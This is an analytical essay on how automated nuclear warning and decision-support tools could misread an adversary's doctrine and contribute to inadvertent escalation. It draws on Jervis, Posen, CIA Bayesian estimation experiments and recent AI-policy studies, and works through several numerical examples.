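# How automated warning and decision aids could misread an adversary's doctrine and cause inadvertent nuclear escalation

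## Signals, doctrine and the machines that interpret them

Inadvertent nuclear escalation occurs when one side deliberately takes an action that it does not expect the other to see as escalatory, and the action moves them closer to nuclear war. Scholars have studied this danger since the Cold War, mostly as a problem of leaders and their staffs misjudging one another, but software now does part of the judging. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) describes artificial intelligence (AI) as increasingly integrated into military systems. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) lists ways analysts fear AI could cause a nuclear crisis, including miscalculation by machines, accidents and the speed of AI-enabled warfare. A program can miscalculate even when it works exactly as its designers planned, because it may misread an adversary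 if it rests on a wrong idea of how that adversary behaves.

Automated warning software can contribute to escalation even when nothing malfunctions. Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are in a dispute over a strait. A's leaders want B to stop sending troops there, so they order forty mobile missile launchers out of their bases and into the forest. They have no plan to fire. Under A's doctrine, dispersing launchers during a crisis is a way to show that A is serious and that a surprise attack on the bases would fail. B's satellites photograph the empty shelters, and B's software counts the missing launchers correctly. But its designers relied on B's own practice, which is to disperse launchers only before using them, so the software reports that A is preparing to attack. B's leaders put their bombers on alert as a precaution. A's staff, who thought they had sent a clear warning, now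 see crews loading bombers and wonder whether B is about to strike.

### How one state reads another

A's dispersal was a signal, which is an act or statement from which another state infers the actor's intentions, whether or not the actor meant it to be noticed. A chose that signal because of its doctrine, meaning a state's settled ideas about when and how it uses force and what its military moves should convey. B treated the same movement as an indicator, an observable event that a warning system counts as evidence of a coming attack. B interpreted the movement using an adversary model, the set of assumptions, written down or learned from data, that a person or tool uses to decide what an opponent's acts mean. B's model was wrong because of mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary thinks as one's own side does.

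Specialists do this too. An article from the NATO Joint Warfare Centre (2025) repeats a warning from experts on Russia that "Western scholars often presume that strategic theory is universal".

Much of the theory here comes from the American political scientist Robert Jervis, who proposed in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that decision-makers fit incoming information into the theories they already hold, and that those theories influence their interpretation more when the information is ambiguous. He drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed participants some playing cards with the colours reversed, such as a red spade. Participants took longer to recognise these cards than ordinary ones, and at first sometimes mistook them for ordinary ones. After correctly identifying one reversed card, they recognised the others much faster.

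Jervis did not think that fitting evidence to existing beliefs was simply irrational. Nobody can interpret facts without some theory, and a government that revised its view of a rival with every stray report would learn nothing. Winston Churchill was right about Hitler and Neville Chamberlain was wrong, but on Jervis's reading both men fitted ambiguous evidence to views they already held. On his account, much misreading comes from the theory used to interpret evidence. A program also needs such a theory, so it can misread an adversary even though it is free of fear and fatigue.

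A theory can also lack the right category. Jervis distinguished three situations: an observer may have no concept for what is happening, may know the concept but think that nothing real fits it, or may accept that it fits some cases but fail to apply it to the present one. British and French leaders in the 1930s, for example, knew that states with unlimited ambitions had existed but did not think they were facing one. The first situation is the hardest to correct, and software designers can easily create it by oversight. If B's program sorts launcher movements only into "routine", "exercise" and "attack preparation", it must put a movement that A meant as a warning into one of those three categories.

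Senders also make errors. Jervis argued that people who have spent weeks planning a move tend to think its message will be obvious. In the first eighteen months of the Second World War, Germany and, to a lesser extent, Britain wanted to limit which targets they bombed. Each knew its own limits and the reasons for apparent exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam, and wrongly assumed that the other side could see them too. Misreading can even happen within one government. In November 1941 Washington told the commander at Pearl Harbor to expect "hostile action", meaning an attack from outside, but he took it to mean sabotage.

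In a later essay, *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis gave an example of a signal that backfired. In 1907–08 President Theodore Roosevelt played up the tension between the United States and Japan, expecting Britain to restrain the Japanese. British officials instead decided that Washington needed a warning. Jervis thought such failures were common because statesmen know that other people's intentions are hard to read but generally believe that their own are clear.

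Jervis also suspected that leaders see hostility that is not there more often than they miss hostility that is, partly because suspicion feels like playing safe. He called these ideas hypotheses in his title and supported them with laboratory findings and well-chosen episodes of diplomatic history. He cautioned against applying results about individuals directly to governments.

### Inadvertent, accidental and deliberate escalation

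Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, follows the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in defining escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. By this definition, A escalated when it moved its launchers, because B believed the move crossed a grave threshold, even though A did not think it had crossed any.

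In deliberate escalation, a state knowingly crosses a line to gain an advantage, show resolve or avoid defeat. Accidental escalation results from an event nobody intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised act. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts deliberately but does not expect its action to escalate the conflict. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026), an article on AI and Russian ideas of deterrence, classifies the danger of misread doctrine as inadvertent because it arises from systems "operating as intended while misinterpreting signals".

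The categories overlap in practice. Johnson imagines a third party breaking into a state's nuclear command and control (the people, procedures and systems through which leaders are warned, decide on nuclear use and send orders). The intruder plants evidence that implicates a rival. The victim may mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack. It might then pre-empt, striking first because it believes an enemy attack is imminent. That strike would be deliberate but based on a mistake.

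Barry Posen developed the standard account of how inadvertent escalation happens. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, Posen (1982) warned that a major conventional war could push leaders towards decisions "they neither intend nor wish to make". In *Inadvertent Escalation*, Posen (1992) based the argument on a study of East-West military competition in Europe during the 1980s. He argued that ordinary land, sea and air fighting can create pressure to use nuclear weapons, without either a mindless accident or a preference for nuclear war. He identified three causes, which Johnson applies to AI.

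The security dilemma is the tendency of one state's defensive measures to make other states less safe. It is most severe when the same equipment serves for both defence and attack. Suppose state A moves its launchers into a forest to make them harder to destroy. The launchers may also be closer to firing. If state B responds, A is likely to see unprovoked malice, because A does not think it has done anything threatening.

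The fog of war, a phrase that goes back to the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, is the confusion that surrounds any military operation. According to Johnson, it makes campaigns harder to control and defensive moves harder to tell from offensive ones, and it increases the fear of a surprise attack.

The remaining cause is offensive doctrine. Armed forces often plan to hit an opponent's air defences and command posts early in a war. If those command posts also serve nuclear forces, the opponent may read a conventional raid as the start of a strike meant to disarm it, and may feel it must use its nuclear weapons or lose them. Clingendael's *Pathways to Disaster* (2023), a Dutch brief on Russia's war against Ukraine, treats this mingling of conventional and nuclear forces as a separate cause, alongside three others similar to Posen's.

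Some scholars think the worry is overdone. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. That is a good reason to doubt that a collision at sea will start a war by itself. It is less reassuring in the case of A and B, where leaders would have authorised any war, but on the basis of a false belief about what the other side was doing.

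### Detection and interpretation

An automated aid may have to detect an act or interpret it. Detection means establishing what is physically happening, such as whether a missile is flying or launchers have left their base. Interpretation means judging whether the adversary is making a threat, protecting itself, rehearsing or preparing to fire.

The best-known computer error in nuclear history was an error of detection. Messmer (2025) recounts in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that in September 1983 a Soviet early warning system mistook sunlight and clouds for missiles and reported that the United States had launched five. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because the system was new and partly because a real American attack was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. His second reason was an interpretation, since he used a belief about how Americans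 would fight to correct what the system had reported. If the Soviet Union had fired in response to the alarm, the escalation would have been accidental, because it would have started from a fault.

Staff can catch detection errors by checking with a different kind of sensor. A satellite can detect the heat of a missile launch, and radar can detect the missile later in its flight. If the satellite reports five missiles and the radar finds none, the staff know that something is wrong.

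There is no equally direct remedy for misinterpretation. Jervis compared the problem to looking at a ball with one eye. A nearby golf ball, a baseball further off and a basketball further still can all cast the same image on the retina, and without other clues the viewer cannot tell which it is. Opening the other eye or taking a few steps forward would supply the clue, but Jervis wrote that people can study the evidence about intentions as long and as objectively as they like and still disagree, with "no general rules to indicate who is correct". B could telephone A and ask, but A would say it was only giving a warning whether that was true or it was about to attack.

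B's model of its adversary affects its estimate of an attack through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if an attack is coming than if it is not. Suppose that before the dispersal B's analysts put the chance of an attack at 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99, and that A would disperse its launchers before 90 per cent of attacks. The new estimate then depends on how often A disperses in a crisis when it does not intend to attack. If the figure in B's model is 2 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 2, or 45. The odds become 45 to 99, and the estimated chance of attack rises to about 31 per cent. If A's doctrine treats dispersal as a normal warning, so that the true figure is 60 per cent, the ratio is only 1.5 and the chance of attack is about 1.5 per cent.

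The numbers are invented, but the problem they illustrate is general. Both calculations start from the same photographs of empty shelters. A second satellite would make B surer that the launchers had gone, but it would not help B choose between 2 and 60 per cent. B cannot easily settle that choice from experience, because nuclear crises are rare. Messmer points out that little data from them exists, and that a system trained on other kinds of crisis is more likely to miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one.

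### The path of a report to a leader

National warning systems differ and much about them is secret, so what follows is a simplified route for B's report.

The first stage is early warning, which consists of the satellites, radars, software and staff that detect and report a possible missile attack. The software is mostly used for detection, that is, deciding whether a flash is a rocket plume. In B's case, it detects no launch. Other satellites photograph A's bases, and vehicle-recognition software finds that forty launchers are missing. So far, B's information is accurate.

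Intelligence analysis comes next, turning an observation such as "forty launchers have left their bases" into a judgment such as "A is preparing to attack". Software may combine the photographs with intercepted radio traffic, public statements and news reports, and compare the result with a list of indicators. Someone has decided which events belong on the list and how much weight each one gets, or a program has learned the weights from past cases. Either way, the weights are a numerical model of the adversary.

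The assessment then reaches a decision aid, software that summarises, forecasts or recommends for a person who keeps the authority to decide. Zatsepina describes Russian interest in tools to model how a crisis might unfold and generate options for senior leaders. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, expects AI to enter the American nuclear forces first through early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. These aids do more interpretation than they may appear to. To rank a bomber alert above a telephone call, an aid must predict how A will react to each, and that prediction again relies on an adversary model, perhaps the same faulty one. Even summarising involves interpretation, because something has to be left out, and a sentence such as "dispersal may also be a warning" is easy to cut.

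B's leader receives a line of text, perhaps with a percentage and a list of options, and has very little time to respond. The count of launchers is reliable and the interpretation of their purpose is a guess, but both appear in the same format. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgment, makes the leader less likely to distinguish between them.

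Scholars disagree about how much software changes this risk. Zatsepina argues that automation makes doctrinal misreading worse because it builds one side's assumptions into fast, opaque systems and makes their output seem objective. Other writers, several of whom she cites, hold that well-designed AI can correct human misreading by analysing a situation more accurately and helping leaders understand an adversary's motives and red lines. A third view is that human control and cautious procedure can contain the danger. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons, and Horowitz expects psychology and organisational behaviour to shape the risk more than the technology does.

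## The case that automation makes doctrinal misreading worse

People misread foreign doctrine even without computers, so critics of automation have to show that software adds to the danger. Zatsepina makes the most direct attempt. She argues that states do not share one idea of deterrence, in reply to the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who held that nuclear weapons keep the peace because leaders can make "easy calculations of what one country can do to another". Russian strategists, for instance, give deterrence a more active and pre-emptive sense than Western ones do. A tool built on one side's idea may therefore misinterpret a rival who works from another.

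Zatsepina's argument is conceptual and draws on Russian doctrine, leaders' statements and other scholars' work. She makes no empirical claim about AI in Russian nuclear decisions. Her sources do show that in 2021 experts at a Russian Defence Ministry research centre recommended using AI to analyse the political and military situation when leaders consider using strategic nuclear forces, with officials keeping the final decision. The recommendation does not prove that such a tool is in service.

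Zatsepina credits Johnson with the idea that a system can work as intended and still misinterpret. Johnson's own article analyzes the problem using the escalation ladder, a metaphor from the American strategist Herman Kahn. Kahn divided the path from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war into 44 rungs. Rivals can manage a crisis more safely if each knows which rung the other thinks it is on. Johnson argues that AI adds new rungs, and that nobody has agreed where they belong.

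A decision aid could misjudge how an adversary would react to an intrusion into its computer networks. According to Johnson's *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020), Chinese analysts would regard a break-in to their nuclear command network as highly escalatory even if the intruder only wanted information, while Russian analysts tend to think their own network is well insulated from such attacks. A decision aid that predicted the same reaction from China and Russia would probably be wrong about one of them. Johnson admits that the discussion is largely speculative, since nobody has yet seen how AI affects a real nuclear crisis.

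Neither author sets out the mechanism in full, but with some help from older work on intelligence warning it can take this form:

1. Designers choose indicators according to their own idea of how a state prepares for war.
2. The weights on those indicators, or the labels on the training data, carry the same idea.
3. Real nuclear crises are too few and too secret to correct it.
4. The software counts linked indicators as separate pieces of evidence.
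5. The result reaches the leader without the assumption that produced it.
6. The leader's precautions become indicators for the other side's software.

### Choosing and weighting the indicators

American intelligence agencies began compiling lists of indicators in about 1948. They relied on general logic, what they knew of the adversary's doctrine, and the adversary's behaviour in recent crises. Their early lists made little distinction between the Soviet Union, China, North Korea and the Vietnamese communists. The agencies compiled separate Soviet and Chinese lists after the two countries had fallen out.

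Mirror-imaging enters most easily when planners reason from general logic about what any attacker must do. Any attacker must give an order to fire, but it is much less certain to disperse its launchers, call up reserves or evacuate its cities. Planners whose own war plans include all three of these steps may not notice that they are optional.

The weights are harder to inspect than the list, but an experiment by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) made them explicit. On 30 August 1969, during a border dispute between the Soviet Union and China, the agency asked six senior analysts how likely the Soviet Union was to launch a nuclear attack on China in September. Their answers ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. According to Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* (1972), the analysts then listed each week the events that had influenced them and estimated how probable each event would have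 been if an attack was coming and if it was not. A version of Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the earlier calculation about A's launchers, turned these estimates into a new probability for each analyst, which Fisk compared with the analyst's own intuitive figure.

In September the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, visited Peking. One analyst took the visit as a strong sign that there would be no war, while another, whom Fisk calls Analyst B, thought it irrelevant. For five of the six analysts the formula had given lower figures than intuition, which proved better because no attack came. For Analyst B, who had started at 85 per cent, its figures were higher than intuition throughout. All six had applied the same formula to the same list of events, so whether it improved on an analyst's judgment depended on what that analyst thought Soviet behaviour meant.

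Six analysts are too few to prove much, and they entered their own numbers, with no software choosing the weights. But the case shows how automation could hide disagreement. In 1969 an official could see that the analysts disagreed. If the CIA had built Analyst B's estimates into a program and sent it to every office, the result would not have included the other five analysts' views.

A program that learns from past cases needs someone to label each troop movement as an exercise, a threat or preparation for an attack. When a crisis ends peacefully, the right label may be impossible to establish. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border in early May, then waited there for more than three months. In July, an analyst could reasonably have labelled the deployment a threat. If the Czechoslovak government had then given way, that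 label might never have been corrected, even though the troops were ready to invade.

B's designers have plenty of data on how their own forces behave before and during exercises, but very little on A's. They might also be tempted to fill the gap with wargames in which B's officers play A's leaders. The program would then learn how B's officers think A behaves, and the amount of training data would make B seem to know much more about A than it does.

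### A short and partly secret record

More historical cases would help, but few are available. Zatsepina notes that famous close calls such as Petrov's false alarm may be only a fraction of the total, because governments keep many records secret. A model trained on the known cases cannot account for the missing ones, and its users may not realise that any are missing.

Secrecy makes doctrine especially hard to learn from past crises. Satellites may have recorded every launcher that A moved, but B's designers need to know why A's leaders moved them, and B is unlikely to have the minutes of their meetings. Doctrine can also change. Russia issued new or revised texts on military doctrine or nuclear deterrence in 2010, 2014, 2020 and 2024, so a program trained on the crises of one period may apply a superseded policy to the next. Zatsepina worries in particular about tools that absorb Cold War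 assumptions, such as the logic of pre-emption, and treat them as permanent.

The gap matters less for forecasts that rest on physical laws than for forecasts about what people intend. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, draws this distinction. A program may be excellent at calculating where a ballistic missile will land, because the same physics governs every missile, but it may fail when it has to infer intentions from actions. An officer who has seen the software predict a hundred impact points correctly may trust it more, even though those predictions are no evidence that it can infer A's reasons for moving launchers.

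### One order, three indicators

Another invented case shows how these errors combine. In a quiet month, B's analysts put the chance that A is about to attack at 1 in 10,000. A's general staff then issues one order raising the readiness of its missile forces, so launchers leave their bases, military radio traffic increases and officers' leave is cancelled. B's software detects all three changes correctly.

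Suppose that, under A's real doctrine, such an order is 10 times as likely before an attack as at other times, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. B multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 9,999 by 10 and gets 10 to 9,999, or a chance of about 0.1 per cent. That is worth watching but gives B little reason to load bombers.

The software can go wrong in two ways. It may be built on the wrong doctrine, so that it treats the order as 100 times more probable before an attack. Or it may be built on the right doctrine but treat the three changes as independent signs, each with a ratio of 10, and multiply the ratios. That is a mistake because the order always produces all three changes, so B learns no more from seeing all of them than from seeing one.

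| What B's software assumes | Ratio applied | Estimated chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Right doctrine, one order | 10 | 0.1% |
| Wrong doctrine, one order | 100 | 1% |
| Right doctrine, three independent signs | 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 | 9% |
| Wrong doctrine, three independent signs | 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 | 99% |

With both errors, the software reports to B's leader that an attack is almost certain, when the true probability is one in a thousand. Alone, the doctrinal error multiplies the odds of an attack by 10 and the counting error multiplies them by 100. Together they multiply the odds by 100,000, rather than 1,000, because the software repeats the doctrinal error for each of the three signs.

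The counting error is an old problem in intelligence work. The organisers of the 1969 experiment wanted every item on their list to be independent, so they would merge two descriptions of the same event into one item. Fisk gives the example of one analyst reporting a Soviet diplomatic approach about American reactions to a war, and another reporting a war-related contact between American and Soviet officials. Fisk admits that keeping the items independent was sometimes difficult. A few years later the CIA's Office of Political Research applied the same method to the Middle East and other possible wars. Schweitzer explains in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* that the office told analysts who saw two overlapping items to rate only one.

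A competent designer knows about this problem and can use statistical methods for linked evidence, but must first know which indicators are linked. That depends on how the adversary's forces work. In B's own forces, separate commanders might decide whether to move launchers and whether to cancel leave, so an observer would learn more from seeing both than from seeing one. In A's forces, a single order triggers both. A designer who assumes that A's command system resembles B's will therefore get both the links and the weights wrong.

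Schweitzer also found that the formula moved probabilities away from 50 per cent faster and further than analysts did by intuition. Enthusiasts for the method saw this as an advantage because people often change their minds too slowly, but it helps only if the ratios are roughly right. The analysts often found the results unsettling at first, but most admitted they later agreed with them. They may have recognised that the formula was right, or they may have got used to its answers.

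### What the leader sees

B's leader sees only the 99 per cent figure, not the assumption about why A alerts its forces. SIPRI's researchers warn that opaque systems may leave out context a decision-maker needs, and that presentation alone can have an effect. The layout of a screen or the wording of a summary may lead someone to an escalatory conclusion even when the software recommends nothing. Understanding the system's logic is only partial protection, because a leader in a crisis may not have time to check it.

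The six analysts' 1969 estimates averaged 37.5 per cent, but four were at 35 per cent or below and Analyst B's was 85 per cent. An official who saw only the average could mistake it for a moderate, fairly settled judgment and would not know that the analysts disagreed. Fisk thought the formula's main benefit was that it recorded each analyst's reasons, which made such disagreements easier to follow. That benefit is lost if a tool uses the formula but reports only the answer.

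Leaders may also share the software's mistaken assumption. Zatsepina notes that a machine's recommendation is more likely to seem authoritative if it fits what its user already believes. Suppose B's leader learned in military training that armies disperse launchers only before using them, and B's software designers learned the same thing from the same manuals. When the software reports that A is preparing to attack, the leader will feel that a second, impartial source has confirmed a private suspicion. But both judgments rest on the same assumption, so the leader repeats the counting error by treating them as independent.

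A human adviser can make the same mistake just as confidently, but the leader can ask for the adviser's reasons and may know from years of experience when that adviser tends to exaggerate. Users of a new tool have no such experience with it. SIPRI's researchers add that systems that communicate in ordinary language can make matters worse, because people who find a system easy to talk to may overestimate what it can do.

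### When both sides use such tools

So far only B has had software. If A has a similar tool, B's response to the first warning becomes new evidence for that tool. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* says that a program in a crisis would have to interpret its own commanders, the enemy's commanders and the enemy's AI. Johnson argues that a program designed to pursue tactical advantage might mistake an attempt to calm the crisis for the prelude to an attack. He cites a RAND wargame that mixed people and machines in various ways. Its tentative findings suggested that AI would be less reliable than people at understanding signals, particularly those of de-escalation.

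The loop can occur even if neither program is aggressive. Suppose both sides begin by estimating a 0.1 per cent chance that the other is about to attack, and both tools treat any new alert by the other side as 10 times more probable if an attack is coming than if it is not. A puts more launchers on alert, and B's estimate rises to 1 per cent. B puts its bombers on alert as a precaution, and A's estimate rises to 1 per cent. If each side then takes a second precaution, both estimates reach about 9 per cent. A third round brings them to 50 per cent, although neither government has decided to attack and each new alert has been a response to the one before.

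Both tools have made the same error as the software that counted one order three times. B's software treats A's second alert as new evidence of A's plans, when it is mostly evidence that A noticed B's bombers. If A always answers a bomber alert with an alert of its own, whether or not it means to attack, the likelihood ratio for that answer is 1 and B's estimate should not change. To get this right, the software would need information about B's own movements and a good account of how they look to A. Producing that account brings back the original problem, because predicting how A will interpret a bomber alert requires knowledge of A's doctrine.

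People fall into such spirals too, as the security dilemma shows. Johnson argues that AI makes them worse mainly because faster warfare leaves less time between moves for somebody to telephone, wait or work out that the other side is reacting. That is plausible, but how much it matters depends on the forces involved. As SIPRI's researchers point out, Russia and the United States keep missiles ready to launch within minutes. China and India typically store their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so there would be more time to discover a mistaken estimate.

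### False reassurance

The same fault can make an attack look less likely than it is. Suppose a crisis has raised the chance of an attack by A to 10 per cent. B's designers believe that A would call up its reserves before 95 per cent of attacks, because B would. In weeks without an attack, A calls up nobody 98 per cent of the time. When a week passes with no call-up, the software divides 5 by 98, gets a likelihood ratio of about 0.05 and lowers its estimate to 0.6 per cent. But A's doctrine is to attack with troops already on duty, and A would skip the call-up before 90 per cent of attacks. The correct ratio is 90 divided by 98, or about 0.92, and the estimate should have stayed above 9 per cent.

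Warning specialists have good reason to count the absence of a sign as evidence. Schweitzer compares it to the dog in the Sherlock Holmes story that did nothing in the night. The inference works only if the observer knows when the sign usually appears.

An extreme assumption does even more damage. If designers decide that A would never attack without evacuating its cities, they give an attack without evacuation a probability of zero. As long as the cities stay full, the estimated chance of attack is also zero, and no other evidence can raise it, because any number multiplied by zero is zero. Schweitzer's office replaced every zero with a very small number so that other evidence could change the estimate, but an analyst still has to choose that number.

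Software can also give false reassurance when no attack is planned. A may disperse its launchers because it fears B, and B's software may classify the movement as a routine exercise. B then holds manoeuvres near A's border, unaware that A's leaders already think they are in danger. Zatsepina gives a slower example, in which a program trained on biased historical data might interpret an adversary's restraint or treaty compliance as weakness and recommend a larger arsenal.

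Governments have made such mistakes without software. In October 1950 Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador in Peking that China would enter the Korean War if American and other United Nations troops crossed the 38th parallel. The warning reached American leaders and was clear enough, but they did not believe China meant it. President Truman and General MacArthur met later that month and agreed that Chinese intervention was unlikely. The troops continued north, and in late November a large Chinese offensive struck them.

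Raising the software's alarm threshold would reduce false warnings but increase false reassurance, and lowering it would do the reverse. To reduce both, the designer would need a better model of A.

### Calibration

Some defenders of automation will say that all these examples describe badly calibrated software. A tool is well calibrated if events to which it gives a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. A tool that gave a 99 per cent chance to events whose true chance was 0.1 per cent would fail that test badly, and a responsible government would correct it before using it.

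This works well when there are outcomes to check it against. Schweitzer describes how American analysts used Bayes' theorem to identify military units in photographs. If a group of ten tanks is common in one type of unit and rare in another, seeing ten tanks is strong evidence for the first type. The analysts began with educated guesses about how common each item was, then supplemented them with a study of units whose identity they already knew. When they turned to political questions, such as whether Israel or Syria was about to attack, they had no known cases of that kind to study and had to rely on their guesses.

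Nuclear warning estimates are even harder to check, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Suppose B's software gave a 1 per cent chance of attack in each of 100 separate crises, and no attack followed. The chance of seeing no attacks would be 37 per cent if that figure was right each time, and about 90 per cent if the right figure was 0.1 per cent, so the record does not show that the software exaggerates. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below 0.1 per cent, B would need about 3,000 such crises without an attack.

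In the 1970s, Schweitzer said the office's studies had "successfully predicted non-events", since they gave low probabilities to wars that did not break out. A program that always predicted no attack would have had the same success. Schweitzer acknowledged that the method's value as a predictor would be hard to judge until one of the wars it was meant to predict happened.

Designers could instead test a tool on conventional wars, which are more common. Such tests are worth running because they would reveal many ordinary faults. But they would show how well the tool predicts nuclear attacks only if states prepare for nuclear war much as they prepare for conventional war. Designers can't learn from these tests whether A's doctrine calls for that.

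The objection has some force, because B can check part of its model against experience. B can partly observe how often A disperses its launchers when it is not about to attack, which is one half of the likelihood ratio. If B's satellites have recorded thirty dispersals in ten years without a launch, software built on the assumption that dispersal almost never happens except before an attack is wrong, and B can correct it. The count is less useful in a crisis, when A may behave differently and B has only a handful of earlier cases. The other half of the ratio is how A would behave before a nuclear attack. B has no cases of this and must rely on what its experts believe about A.

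## The case that automation can correct human misreading

If B scrapped its software, its leaders would still need an estimate of how A behaves before a nuclear attack, and they would get it from the same experts. Defenders of automation therefore need only show that a staff reads an adversary better with a tool than without one.

Humans have a poor record of reading adversaries. Truman and MacArthur dismissed China's warning in 1950 without any automated aid to mislead them, and American officials misjudged Soviet fears in the early 1980s. Analysts assume that adversaries think as they do, tire during long crises and, as Jervis argued, fit new reports to what they already believe.

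In a 2018 paper for RAND, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn considered an AI that would advise people on escalation but have no connection to the launchers. Some of the experts they consulted doubted that anyone would build systems capable enough to upset the nuclear balance, while others thought it possible and wanted AI kept out of nuclear war altogether. According to RAND's announcement, carried by ScienceBlog, the researchers thought AI might eventually make fewer errors than people while remaining fallible, and that this would be stabilising in the long term. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that if AI can predict an adversary's responses better than people can, it is irresponsible not to use it.

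A tool can help even if it is no more accurate than the staff. Suppose B's analysts must judge whether each of 100 movements by A is a warning or preparation for an attack, and they and the tool each get 30 wrong. If the tool is built on the analysts' own assumptions, it will probably get the same 30 wrong, and B will gain nothing. If its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, the analysts and the tool will disagree on 42 movements, and the analysts will be wrong on 21 of those. Reviewing every disagreement gives the analysts a chance to catch 21 of their 30 mistakes, but it also means reopening 21 correct judgments. They will still miss the nine mistakes that the tool shares.

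### Better detection and more time

The most modest claim is that AI can establish the facts more reliably. In an essay for SIPRI (2019), Vincent Boulanin argued that machine learning, which learns patterns from examples, could help a military identify more quickly and reliably whether a nuclear attack is under way. A launch-detection program has to distinguish a missile's exhaust from sunlight on clouds, and engineers can train it on recordings of test launches, space rockets and ordinary weather. Boulanin also described a US Navy project to infer intentions and threats from surveillance images. That is harder because it requires images of people whose intentions are known. Boulanin considered such algorithms too unpredictable for nuclear command and control itself.

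Better detection can sometimes settle a question of interpretation. B might learn something about A's purpose by monitoring A's warheads, though not from a second photograph of the empty shelters. Suppose A stores its warheads apart from its launchers, as China and India do in peacetime. If B's software finds that no warheads have left their depot, A is not about to fire nuclear missiles from the forest, whatever its doctrine. The inference fails only if A has warheads somewhere that B has not looked.

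AI could also give leaders more time to think by detecting preparations earlier or passing orders faster. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA for the US State Department, puts the time between the launch of intercontinental missiles and the first explosions at roughly 30 minutes. Crews would need 5 to 15 of those minutes to carry out an order.

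In October 1962, analysts alerted senior officials at least 36 hours after an American U-2 aircraft photographed Soviet forces in Cuba. They first had to receive, process and interpret the film, partly with a room-sized computer that estimated the length of the missiles. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that an AI system might have shortened the delay. It would have needed many labelled photographs of missiles and their equipment, the kind of data intelligence agencies collect anyway.

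Messmer thinks that AI could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it gave leaders more time to decide. How much this would help with misread doctrine depends on how a leader uses the time. Ten more minutes would help a leader who has two explanations to compare much more than a leader who has only a figure of 99 per cent.

### Motives and red lines

Other defenders of AI expect it to help with interpretation directly. Black, Eken and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, suggest that it could assess threats faster and more accurately, and help a government understand a foreign leader's psychology and networks of influence. This would require speeches, biographies, records of past decisions and intelligence on who advises whom. They also report that some advocates say AI does not suffer from emotion or fatigue. That would help on a long watch, but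 a program built on a mistaken reading of an adversary's doctrine will keep applying that reading. Black and colleagues list deep uncertainty about AI's effects among their most important findings.

Governments are already building tools of this kind. The New York Times' *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025) describes a program, developed over two years, that lets CIA analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. An analyst could use it to test a message before a diplomat delivers it, but a lifelike answer is not evidence that the real leader would respond the same way.

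In a policy brief in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), international relations scholars Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that AI could support "security dilemma sensibility" by finding patterns in historical and current data that analysts overlook. Leaders show this sensibility when they are open to the possibility that an adversary is acting out of fear, and recognise that their own actions may have caused the fear. Wheeler and Holmes use thought experiments on the Cuban Missile Crisis and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise, which illustrate how a tool might help but do not establish that one would have. They also warn that relying heavily on AI could weaken the personal contact through which leaders come to trust each other.

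A tool that does what Wheeler and Holmes want would need data about its own side. B's software cannot suggest that A dispersed its launchers out of fear of B's bombers unless it has data on where those bombers were that week. McDonnell and colleagues propose something similar, a program that would warn a government when its routine missile tests, exercises or reconnaissance flights might cross an opponent's red lines. B's own schedules already contain half of the data such a program would need. B would have to estimate the other half, A's red lines, but even a rough list might stop B from holding manoeuvres near A's border in the week when A is most afraid.

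McDonnell and colleagues also suggest training option-generating software to favour de-escalation. In their account, most of President Kennedy's advisers in 1962 recommended steps that would have led to nuclear war, and only Adlai Stevenson and, to a lesser extent, George Ball argued against military action. A future president might have no such advisers. The software would guarantee that the president hears the case for restraint, which is useful when staff have misread a warning as an attack. But it would recommend restraint whether or not the adversary was preparing to attack, so its advice would not be evidence of the adversary's intentions.

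### A second reading from the original texts

A model that reads an adversary's language could offer an interpretation that the staff had missed. English writers, for example, usually translate the Russian term *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie* as "strategic deterrence". In English, deterrence normally means preventing an attack by threatening a response, so once the shooting starts, deterrence has failed. *Sderzhivanie* literally means holding back, and Russians also use it for "containment". Zatsepina cites a definition from the Russian Defence Ministry's military encyclopaedia that includes measures with and without the use of force. The concept applies in both wartime and peacetime.

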